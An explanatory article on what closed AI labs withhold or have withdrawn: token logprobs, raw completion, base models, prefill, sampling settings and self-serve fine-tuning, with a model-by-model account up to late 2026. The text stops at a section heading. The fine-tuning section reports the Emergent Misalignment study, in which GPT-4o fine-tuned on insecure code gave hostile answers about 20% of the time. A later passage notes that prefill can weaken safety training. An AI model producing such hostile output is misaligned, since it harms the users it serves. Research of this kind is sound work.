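# What closed AI labs withhold: token probabilities, raw text completion, and architecture and training details

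## What can a model provider show or hide?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time by calculating how likely each possible next piece is. The companies behind the strongest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell them mainly as a service. The model stays on the company's computers, and customers send it text and receive text back. Such a model is *closed*. A model is *open-weight* if anyone can download its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

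The provider of a closed model decides whether to return the probabilities behind each word, whether to let users give the model any text to continue or only messages in a chat format, and whether to publish the model's size, design and training data. Researchers once took much of this for granted, but the providers of the strongest models have since withdrawn a good part of it. Understanding what they have withdrawn requires knowing roughly how a model produces text.

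### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it knows, typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 entries, according to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers. Given some text, the model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

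probability of token i = e^(logit i) / sum over all tokens j of e^(logit j)

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits of 3, 2 and 0. Their exponentials add up to 28.47, and dividing each one by that sum gives the probabilities.

| Next token | Logit | e^logit | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | 20.09 | 0.705 | −0.35 |
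| Sydney | 2 | 7.39 | 0.259 | −1.35 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 1.00 | 0.035 | −3.35 |

The last column shows the *logprob*, the natural logarithm of the probability. A logprob of 0 means certainty, and more negative logprobs mean less likely tokens. The gaps between logprobs equal the gaps between logits (1 between Canberra and Sydney, 2 between Sydney and Melbourne). Softmax loses only a constant, since adding 10 to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged. A full list of logprobs therefore contains nearly all the information in the logits.

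The software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, a step called *sampling*. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit. In the example, "Sydney" comes up about one time in four. A customer who sees only the word "Sydney" cannot tell whether the model gave it a probability of 26% or 99%.

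Many APIs (the interfaces that customers' programs use to send requests to a model) let the customer adjust how tokens are drawn with a setting called temperature, which divides every logit by a chosen number before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, Canberra's probability rises to 0.879; at 2 it falls to 0.547. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) defines logprobs as the values at temperature 1, so the setting does not affect them. The paper also notes that the logprobs a real service returns vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the provider's hardware processes many customers' requests together.

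The model computes probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every step, whether or not the customer sees any of them. APIs that return logprobs usually send the *top-k logprobs*, those of the k most likely tokens, with k capped at 5 or 20. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Google's introduction to the feature, Dong (2025) gives a sample output for classifying the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot." The label "Neutral" has a logprob of −0.0214, "Positive" −4.8219 and "Negative" −5.6293, which correspond to probabilities of about 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%. A developer can use such numbers to send doubtful cases to a person. They show how strongly the model favoured each label but not why, so Dong overstates what they reveal by presenting them as a view into the model's reasoning.

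### Generated text and supplied text

Logprobs come in two kinds, and many of the checks outsiders want to run depend on the rarer one. The common kind covers tokens the model has just generated. For example, OpenAI's chat API returns the logprob of each output token, along with a few alternatives at each position, according to OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023).

The other kind covers text that the user supplies. The user submits a passage, and the provider reports the log probability the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. In the example above, if the user submits "The capital of Australia is Melbourne", the last token gets −3.35, even though the model would seldom have written it.

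The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the passage's logprob is the sum of its tokens' logprobs. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* shows how testers use these sums to score multiple-choice questions. They join the question to each candidate answer, add up the logprobs of the answer's tokens only, and count the answer with the highest sum as the model's choice. This method suits models without chat training because they don't have to follow an instruction or put their answers in a set format. The same sums can be used to calculate *perplexity*, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Perplexity is e raised to the average logprob with its sign reversed. Three tokens with the logprobs in the table would have a perplexity of about 5.4, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among five or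 six equally likely tokens.

NVIDIA's method needs an API that accepts plain text instead of chat messages and can "echo" the input back with its logprobs. Logprobs for generated tokens are a poor replacement because the API returns them only for the top k tokens. If the token of interest is not among those, the user learns only that its logprob is no higher than the lowest one listed.

Without logprobs, one can still estimate probabilities by asking the same thing many times and counting the answers. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), a paper on scoring sentences by how much they surprise a model, mentions this fallback for closed models and notes that it is less efficient than a single measurement. The difference can be very large. If a sentence has ten tokens, each with Sydney's probability of 0.259, the model would produce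 that exact sentence about once in 720,000 attempts, whereas one pass over the supplied text gives its probability directly.

### Base models, chat models and three forms of request

Developers first train a model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a *base model*, which continues text rather than answering the user. Barolo gave the same instruction to two versions of a small model from the French company Mistral. The base version continued the instruction as text, and the version with further training answered it.

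That further training, or post-training, has several stages. In the first, the model learns from examples that pair an instruction with a good response. It still learns to predict the next token, but only the tokens of the response count towards the score, as *Position* (2025), a critique of reasoning tests on base models, explains. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early system trained this way, used roughly 13,000 such examples, by Barolo's account; current models often use millions. Developers then train the model to give answers that people prefer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, describes a last stage for reasoning and carrying out tasks, in which developers reward the model for results that a program can check.

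Post-training changes a model's token probabilities. A chat model's logprobs reflect what an assistant is likely to say, while a base model's stay closer to the text it learned from. A provider that offers only the chat model therefore withholds the base model's probabilities, even if it returns every logprob from the chat model.

*Chat templates*, documentation from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models, stresses that a chat model still continues a sequence of tokens. Software converts the conversation into one text, with special marker tokens that show who is speaking. The last marker opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. If the software leaves that marker out, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

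A customer can put the same request to a model in three forms, depending on what the provider allows.

| Form | What the customer sends | What the model receives | A likely continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | "What is the capital of Australia?" | A marker that opens the user's turn, the question, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn | "The capital of Australia is Canberra." |
| Chat with prefill | The same question, plus the first words of the answer: "The capital of Australia is" | The same markers and question, then those first words | "Canberra." |
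| Raw completion | "The capital of Australia is" | Those five words alone | "Canberra, a planned city about 280 kilometres from Sydney…" |

In an app, the provider usually adds instructions before the user's question. *Prefill* keeps the chat format but lets the customer write the start of the model's answer. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it in 2025 for skipping preambles and enforcing output formats. Claude models from version 4.6 on no longer accept it, according to the documentation of Agno, a toolkit for building AI agents.

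*Raw completion* removes the chat format. The customer can supply half a page of a novel and see whether the model continues it word for word, or supply a list of examples with the last one unfinished. A base model given the full question about Australia in this form might well produce a second quiz question instead of an answer. However, a raw-completion interface does not always provide a base model. OpenAI's *Create completion*, the reference for the company's raw-completion interface, lists among its models gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which was trained to follow instructions.

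### Levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks ways of releasing a model on a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, uses a similar scale with separate steps for fine-tuning and for releasing data and code under restrictions. Neither scale distinguishes an API that returns only text from one that returns logprobs or accepts raw text. These differences matter a great deal to anyone measuring a closed model, so the list below treats each kind of access separately.

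| Level | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| App | Type messages and read the answers, subject to the provider's own instructions and filters |
| Chat API | Send messages from a program, in large numbers and with some control over settings |
| API with logprobs | See how probable each generated token was, and a few alternatives to it |
| Raw completion | Have the model continue any text; where the provider also returns logprobs for supplied text, score that text |
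| Fine-tuning | Train a copy of the model further on one's own examples, while the weights stay with the provider |
| Weights | Run the model on one's own machines, read every logit and internal value, and change the model at will |
| Weights with data and training code | Trace what the model does back to what it learned from, and repeat or vary the training |

The order is rough, since a provider can sell fine-tuning without returning logprobs, or return logprobs only in the chat format. Specialists often use coarser terms from software testing: black-box access (inputs and outputs only), grey-box (some view of the internals) and white-box (all of the internals). They do not fully agree on what each term covers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts logprobs as grey-box and the model's written-out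 reasoning as black-box, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent inspections of AI companies, counts both as grey-box. So if a company says it gave testers "grey-box access", they may or may not have seen any token probabilities.

The largest step is releasing the weights. Anyone who has them can compute logprobs for any text, generated or supplied, and can write the model's input without a chat format. The release includes a base model only if the developer publishes that version too, as many do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer cannot recall weights once they are public, while the provider of an API can drop a feature with its next model.

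People who can download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from 2024, takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips even in compressed form, which cost about $200,000 without servers. A university group without that equipment may find it easier to study a closed model with an API that gives extensive access than an open model.

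### Access and disclosure

All the levels above concern *access*, meaning what an outsider can run. *Disclosure* is what the developer says about the model: how many parameters (individual weights) it has, how its parts fit together, what data it learned from, and how much computing the training took. Charnock and colleagues call the two "model access" and "model information". *Frontier AI Auditing* uses "access" for both and calls disclosure "outside-the-box" access.

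A developer can release a model's weights without disclosing much about the model, or disclose information about it without releasing the weights. Most open-weight developers publish neither the training data nor the training code, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* avoids calling their models open source. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a scorecard of what AI developers make public, found that Writer, a company that sells language models to businesses, disclosed a good deal about a model whose weights it didn't release, while some open-weight developers disclosed little.

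The two partly overlap. Running a downloaded model requires knowing its architecture, so releasing the weights reveals the model's size and design even if the developer never describes them, but it does not reveal the training data. Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, publishes data, code and training logs along with the weights of its OLMo models, and Barolo describes such projects as rare.

Outsiders have to take most disclosures about a closed model on trust. If a provider states a parameter count, a customer with only a chat window has no direct way to check it. More access can let outsiders check more, and can also reveal details the provider did not intend to share. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who receives logprobs may be able to work out the model's *hidden dimension*, which is the length of the vector it computes at each position and one measure of its size.

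## Which models still return token probabilities?

Some older models still return logprobs, though several of them will soon be shut down. OpenAI's smaller models apparently also return them when the customer turns reasoning off. OpenAI has withdrawn logprobs from GPT-6 Astra, Google has withdrawn them from its Gemini 3 models, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude.

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) compares two methods of automated grading, one of which depends on logprobs, so it lists which models return them. The table below extends that list to December 2026, using OpenAI's documentation, a survey of API providers and posts on the OpenAI and Google developer forums. "Alternatives" is the maximum number of candidate tokens the API lists at each position. "Unconfirmed" means these sources do not settle the question.

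| Company | Model | Released | Logprobs | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | Aug 2024 | Yes, until 14 January 2027 | 20 |
| | o1 | Dec 2024 | No | |
| | GPT-4.1 | Apr 2025 | Yes, until 14 January 2027 | 20 |
| | GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | No | |
| | GPT-5.1 | Nov 2025 | With reasoning off, by users' accounts | 5 |
| | GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | In some configurations | 5 |
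| | GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | In some configurations | 5 (20 by one user's account) |
| | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 | Apr and Jul 2026 | Unconfirmed | |
| | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Sept 2026 | No | |
| | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Sept and Oct 2026 | Probably, with reasoning off | Not stated |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Nov 2026 | Unconfirmed | |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Jun 2025 | Yes | 20 |
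| | Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Nov 2025 and Feb 2026 | No, though the previews did for a time | |
| | Gemini 4 | 2026 | Unconfirmed | |
| Anthropic | All Claude models | | Never | |
| xAI | All models available in a 2025 survey | | Yes, at that time | 8 |

### OpenAI

The first gap in OpenAI's support for logprobs came with its reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace before they answer. According to a reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, no reasoning model had returned logprobs, including the first, o1-preview. Customers who needed them could stay with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, but GPT-5, the company's new main model in August 2025, was also a reasoning model.

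The developer who started the thread had used logprobs to judge how far to trust answers based on retrieved documents, but had to remove them when switching from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini. According to the reply, gpt-5-chat, a variant that does not reason, did not return them either. OpenAI did not mention logprobs in the August 2025 entry for GPT-5 in its *Changelog* (2026), a running list of API changes. Customers who requested them received the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

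Logprobs came back with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, again without a mention in the changelog. That model introduced a reasoning effort of "none", which turns reasoning off. Users found that the API returned logprobs with this setting, including up to five alternatives for each token.

Support for logprobs was less consistent in the next models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another forum thread, a developer reported that requests for GPT-5.2's logprobs had started to fail a few days earlier with an uninformative server error. Another user could not reproduce the complete failure, but found that GPT-5.1 worked with up to five alternatives, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned one and failed on requests for two or more. According to a later post, GPT-5.4 now worked with 20 alternatives, but the smaller GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

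These failures look more like a fault than a policy, because users in the thread got a general server error rather than the message OpenAI's API has for customers who aren't allowed to request logprobs from a model. Hsiao's limit of five for GPT-5.4 probably differs from the 20 that the forum user obtained because the two tested it at different times or with different settings. Hsiao did get usable logprobs from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for the grading experiment.

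A limit of five alternatives matters for some ordinary tasks. If a developer asks a model to rate an essay from 1 to 10, a list of 20 alternatives will usually include most or all of the ratings, while a list of five can include at most half of them.

OpenAI's changelog entry of 3 September 2026 lists changes that customers should plan for with GPT-6 Astra, including that the model does not support logprobs, a custom temperature or a reasoning effort of "none". For the rest of the family, OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprob settings from their requests "when reasoning effort is not `none`". GPT-6.1 Sol also lacks the "none" setting, so it cannot return logprobs under this rule. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra do offer that setting.

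The guide does not state that those three models return logprobs, but the condition would make little sense if they never did. It also doesn't give the number of alternatives. The trouble with GPT-5.2 shows that a request can meet OpenAI's conditions and still fail, so a developer who depends on logprobs would need to send a test request to each model.

Even if the smaller models return logprobs, these apply to answers given without reasoning. Most customers who pay for a reasoning model want it to reason first, which may change its answer or make it much more certain of the same one. A probability of 60% with reasoning off is a poor guide to the probability of that answer after reasoning.

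It is less clear whether two other generations return token probabilities. GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, accepts "none", according to OpenAI's guide to that model, but its changelog entry does not mention logprobs. The entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, dated 17 November, describes other API changes and refers developers to a migration guide, but does not mention logprobs either. The GPT-6.2 models more likely than not don't return them, since the Astra and Sol models just before them didn't and OpenAI announced no reversal in the changelog up to 24 November.

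OpenAI will soon retire the models with the fullest access. It will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, on 14 October 2026, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months. GPT-5.1 will follow on 1 April 2027, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 have no announced shutdown date. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and customers who move to it may be able to keep logprobs by turning reasoning off. Some customers may also be able to keep using a retired model by paying for dedicated capacity, but OpenAI arranges this through its sales team and does not promise it.

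### Google

Google added logprobs later than OpenAI and stopped offering them on new models within about a year. It sells Gemini to developers through Vertex AI, which is part of its cloud business, and through the Gemini API, which developers can set up on a site called AI Studio. Google announced logprobs on Vertex AI on 16 July 2025. According to Dong's introduction to the feature, it could return between 1 and 20 alternatives for each token.

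Some customers had already been using logprobs. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user described almost a year of inconsistent access. The feature had worked at times, then only through Vertex AI, then through the Gemini API, and for a few months through both.

That period ended around 24 October 2025, when the Gemini API began to reject requests for logprobs from Gemini 2.5 models. Users in the thread reported that the same code had worked the day before. They found no announcement, and one concluded that Google had silently removed the feature. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, still returned logprobs, and another user got them from Gemini 2.5 Pro by switching to Vertex AI.

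In early 2026, a developer reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had stopped returning logprobs on Vertex AI that day. The API instead returned a message that the models did not support them. A second user saw the same failure and guessed that Google was preparing to move the models from preview to full release. That user also reported that Gemini 2.5 had stopped returning logprobs.

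The failure on Gemini 2.5 was either temporary or limited to some customers. By the summer, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, could get logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.6 Flash by either route. J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug or a decision. Someone replied that it was "WAI" ("working as intended") and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models", but gave no reason. The reply matches what users were seeing, but the thread does not show whether the person who wrote it works for Google, so it is weaker evidence than a notice in Google's documentation.

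These reports seem to contradict Hsiao's table, which has "No" for both Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table probably lists each model's release month alongside the access it gave when Hsiao checked, and Hsiao published in September 2026, after the previews had stopped returning logprobs. Because the table has only one yes or no per model, it can't show that Google turned the feature off partway through, so the "No" doesn't mean that Gemini 3 Pro lacked logprobs when it came out in November 2025. Hsiao's paper also places the withdrawal inconsistently, at Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main text and at 3.0 Pro in the appendix.

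A researcher who measured the Gemini 3 Pro preview's token probabilities in its first months could not repeat the measurement a few months later, even on the same model. The forum reply covers only the 3.X models, so it does not establish whether Gemini 4, Google's current generation, returns logprobs.

### Anthropic, xAI and the wider market

Claude has never returned logprobs, according to Hsiao. Anthropic's customers therefore never had to rewrite software that depended on them, but nobody outside the company has been able to use them to compare one generation of Claude with the next.

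xAI, the company behind the Grok models, was more open in 2025. Chauvin and colleagues tested the models sold through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 60 API providers through one interface. Every xAI model available there returned logprobs, with eight alternatives for each token. Hsiao calls GPT the only leading family that still returns logprobs across several releases, but that comparison covered GPT, Claude and Gemini and left out xAI. The result for xAI is now a year old, however, and does not show whether its later models do the same.

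The OpenRouter test also gives a rough picture of the wider market. Chauvin and colleagues found 813 endpoints, each of which is one model sold by one provider. They sent the single letter "x" to each and got a valid response from 710. When they repeated the request and asked for logprobs, 164 of the 710 (23%) returned them.

That figure is a share of endpoints, not of closed models. Several companies can sell the same open-weight model, and each counts as a separate endpoint. The 164 included many open-weight models, such as versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Chauvin and colleagues went on to monitor 189 endpoints that returned logprobs. Only 37 belonged to OpenAI, xAI or Microsoft's cloud service Azure, and the other 152 came from companies that mainly run open-weight models. Among closed models, the share that returned logprobs could have been well below or above 23%.

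Access also varied by seller. Azure and Fireworks, a hosting company, listed five alternatives, while most other providers listed 20. Customers therefore saw fewer probabilities when they used GPT-4o through Azure than when they bought it directly from OpenAI.

A provider can also keep offering logprobs but make them more expensive to collect. Chauvin and colleagues had kept the cost of regular checks very low by requesting one output token at a time. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, at least for requests that asked for logprobs. The researchers learned of the change from an error message. OpenAI's own API still accepted requests for one token.

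## Can outsiders still use raw completion or base models?

Outsiders can almost never use raw completion or base models from the leading closed model families. OpenAI began selling raw completion to the public in 2020, but its last base models appear to have gone offline on 28 September 2026. Anthropic's newer Claude models reject prefill, the closest thing to raw completion within a chat format. None of the three leading companies sells a base version of its current flagship.

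### OpenAI's completions endpoint

OpenAI launched its completions API endpoint, which takes raw text, in June 2020. The four original models (ada, babbage, curie and davinci) were GPT-3 base models, and the endpoint could return logprobs for text the customer supplied.

OpenAI added a chat endpoint in March 2023, and by July it accounted for 97% of the API's GPT usage, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* (2023). OpenAI then labelled the completions endpoint "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new models there publicly. It argued that structured prompts often give better results. They also separate instructions from user content, which lowers the risk of prompt injection, where text from a user or document is disguised as an instruction. Retiring old models would also free computing capacity.

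The 97% is weaker evidence of what customers preferred than it looks, because the chat models were far cheaper. OpenAI listed davinci at $20 per million tokens and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chat model, at $1.50 to $2. The figure also measures volume, so it doesn't show how many researchers still relied on raw completion.

OpenAI shut down the four original models on 4 January 2024. It replaced them with two newer base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, and replaced its older instruction-following models with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. It also retired code-davinci-002, the base model of the GPT-3.5 generation. OpenAI recommended gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the replacement, so users had to switch from a base model to one with further training.

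The three remaining models were already old when OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would shut them down a year later. OpenAI's information page for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct compares the model's abilities to those of "GPT-3 era models" and gives September 2021 as its knowledge cutoff. OpenAI had already stopped new fine-tuning of babbage-002 and davinci-002 in October 2024, and Microsoft's *Legacy models* lists 27 January 2025 for both on Azure.

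The shutdown very probably went ahead. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Deprecations* still gave 28 September as the date for all three models, and by November they were no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, where a postponed model would normally stay. endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, an independent tracker, marks babbage-002 and davinci-002 as ended on 28 September, but it may have copied the date from OpenAI, and it doesn't list gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. OpenAI does sometimes miss its dates. For example, it kept the coding model codex-mini-latest running until 12 February 2026, almost four weeks longer than planned.

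In November, OpenAI's reference page for the endpoint still listed the three models and no others, apparently because nobody had updated it. Customers' fine-tuned copies of babbage-002 and davinci-002, and some model names such as "gpt-4-completions", did outlast September, with a shutdown date of 23 October. Since then the endpoint has probably had no public models. OpenAI's recommended replacements are all chat models.

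### The GPT-4 base model

OpenAI never sold the GPT-4 base model, but it did let some researchers use it. *Azure OpenAI in Foundry Models*, a customer's question on Microsoft's support site, cites a March 2023 tweet in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered researchers access. According to *Researcher Access Grant*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, an OpenAI application form listed "GPT-4 Base Access" as one of three options after GPT-4o mini's release in July 2024. The thread doesn't show how many applicants got access.

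Those who did get access faced limits on what they could publish. In *Impressions from base-GPT-4*, a LessWrong forum discussion, a user called janus could describe the model's outputs but was still waiting for OpenAI's permission to share them. Janus found the step up from code-davinci-002 to base GPT-4 larger than the step from GPT-3 to code-davinci-002. The model was also more sensitive to flaws in the prompt than earlier base models, and tended to stop or turn strange when the text was incoherent. These impressions come from a few long sessions in which janus generated four continuations at a time and kept the best, so they partly reflect janus's choices.

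Some users did publish results. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran the GPT-4 base model and four chat models in simulated international crises.

This route now seems closed to ordinary applicants. According to the *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits, valid for 12 months, for "publicly available models", which exclude every base model newer than davinci-002. OpenAI may still make private arrangements, but there is no public sign of outside access to a GPT-5 or GPT-6 base model.

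### Prefill and sampling settings

Anthropic's API has only ever offered models trained as assistants. Its first interface, the Text Completions API, took a single block of text, but customers had to format it as a conversation between a human and an assistant. Claude 3 and later models required a newer interface built around messages, so the Text Completions API probably had no models left after Anthropic retired Claude 2.0 and 2.1 in July 2025. Anthropic removed the old API from its Python software kit in August 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*.

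The newer interface still allowed prefill, but Anthropic ended support for it with Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June, returned an error if a customer tried to use prefill. In October the restriction reached Anthropic's cheapest line, when the company warned that it could break code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Claude Haiku 5.5. Of the models still on general sale, probably only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 accept prefill. Raw continuation and prefill can both weaken the effect of a model's safety training, which gives providers a reason to restrict them.

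Anthropic also took away control over how Claude draws its tokens. Customers used to be able to set the temperature, *top_k*, which limits the draw to the k most likely tokens, and *top_p*, which limits it to the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, rejected non-default values for all three settings, as did Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. Haiku 5.5 can reject them too. OpenAI doesn't allow custom temperature or top_p values on GPT-6 Astra.

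Customers can therefore no longer ask for more repeatable or more varied answers. The fixed values also affect researchers who estimate probabilities by counting repeated answers. In May 2025 Anthropic lowered its default top_p from 0.999 to 0.99, which excludes the tokens that make up roughly the least likely 1% of the probability at each step. If the newer models keep that default, a token in that group will never appear at that step, however often researchers repeat the request.

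Anthropic doesn't explain in its release notes why it removed the settings. Watermarking may be one reason. In November 2026, the company started to watermark text from some older models and warned that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might lack the watermark if the customer had changed one of the three settings. But Anthropic had blocked the settings on Opus 4.7 more than six months earlier, so watermarking may not have been the original reason.

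Newer Claude models return their reasoning in a form that customers can send back with the next message but can't read in full. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects this reasoning if the customer has changed an earlier message or the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. A researcher who wants to change one early sentence and see how the model's response differs must therefore leave out the reasoning that came after it.

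Google has also kept its Gemini base models private. The Gemini API takes a conversation as a list of turns and offers only models with assistant training. The base models Google publishes are from Gemma, its family of smaller open-weight models. Google has been less strict about sampling, at least until recently. Its guide to Gemini 3 strongly recommended leaving the temperature at 1.0 but did not forbid other values. Whether Gemini 4 accepts prefill or a custom temperature is unconfirmed.

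### What the replacements cover

The providers' main substitute for prefill is *structured outputs*, a feature that forces the answer to fit a format the developer specifies. Anthropic introduced it in November 2025 and took it out of beta on 29 January 2026, a week before dropping prefill with Opus 4.6. For other uses, developers can put instructions in the system prompt. OpenAI offered users of raw completion the chat endpoint instead. It pointed out that a chat request with a single user message can look much like a completion prompt, although the model that receives it is still an assistant.

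| Earlier use of prefill or raw completion | Replacement | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Getting an answer in a fixed data format | Structured outputs | Better than prefill, since the format is guaranteed |
| Skipping introductions, setting a tone or role | System prompt | Usually well, but the model may not comply |
| Resuming an answer that was cut off | A message asking the model to go on | Partly, since the model may rephrase or start again |
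| Filling a gap between two passages | A chat instruction with both passages | Partly, for the same reason |
| Seeing how the model continues an exact text | None | |
| Comparing a model before and after assistant training | None | |

Most commercial uses fall in the first two rows, so an ordinary developer loses some convenience and has to rewrite some code. The last two rows matter mainly to researchers.

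### The end of self-serve fine-tuning

Fine-tuning gave outsiders another way to study a closed model. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in three steps.

| Date | Who can no longer start a fine-tuning job |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | Everyone else |

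Customers can keep using a fine-tuned model until OpenAI shuts down the model it was built from, which for most will be soon. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user listed the models that would remain after the shutdowns announced by July 2026 and marked only four as open to fine-tuning: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions. OpenAI will shut down all four on 14 January 2027, so a customer who trains a model on the last permitted day will have about eight days to use it, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity. Another user in the thread objected to losing models that customers had spent "disproportionate amounts of time" adjusting, and a third planned to move to open-weight models.

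Safety researchers also lose fine-tuning as a research tool. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o did not. After January, outsiders will not be able to run this experiment on an OpenAI flagship model through the public service.

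However, the service was never as good as having the weights. In *Impressions from base-GPT-4*, gwern argued that OpenAI's fine-tuning trained only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and that OpenAI hid some of the settings. gwern noted that if a model fine-tuned this way still fails at a task, that does not prove the model is incapable of it. This objection does not apply to Betley and colleagues' result, because they did find a change in behaviour.

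### Research that needs a base model

If a chat model's answers lean towards one political party, the lean may come from the text it was first trained on or from the people who rated its answers during post-training. Researchers can find out which by testing the same model before and after post-training, but not by testing the chat model alone.

OpenAI compared the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It gave both versions multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, and compared the probability each version put on an answer with how often such answers were right. In a well-calibrated model, answers with a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. The average gap was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training. The result covers one model and part of one test, but it shows that post-training can make a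 model's probabilities less reliable as a measure of confidence.

Outsiders couldn't repeat that on GPT-6 Astra or Claude, because neither returns logprobs or has a public base version. They can still ask the chat model how confident it is, or count how often it gives each answer over many attempts, but they have no logprobs or base model to compare the result with.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) could do more from outside because OpenAI then sold access to base models. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* they asked nine models 1,498 questions from US opinion polls, recorded the probability of each answer, and compared these probabilities with the views of 60 demographic groups. The base models came closest to the views of people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's models trained on human feedback came closest to those of liberal, wealthier and better-educated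 people. The most recent of these, text-davinci-003, gave a probability of more than 99% to approving of Joe Biden, so it also lost most of the variety found among real respondents.

Even this comparison was imperfect, because OpenAI built text-davinci-003 from code-davinci-002, not from davinci, the largest OpenAI base model in the study. Some of the difference between text-davinci-003 and davinci could therefore come from differences in pretraining, the first stage of training. A clean test must compare an assistant with the exact base model it was built from.

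An outsider could repeat only the chat half of the study on a current flagship model, by asking each question many times and counting the answers. No one can rerun the original study on the same OpenAI models, because the company shut down both davinci and text-davinci-003 in January 2024. Researchers can cleanly compare the base and post-trained versions of open-weight models when developers publish both, but they then have to assume that a closed model with different data and post-training would behave the same way.

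## What do the labs publish about architecture and training, and what does the law require?

In 2020 OpenAI described its largest model in enough detail for outsiders to check the figures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish even a parameter count for their flagship models. Laws in the EU, California and New York now require some disclosure, mostly about training data and safety, but none requires labs to make a model's architecture public.

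### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

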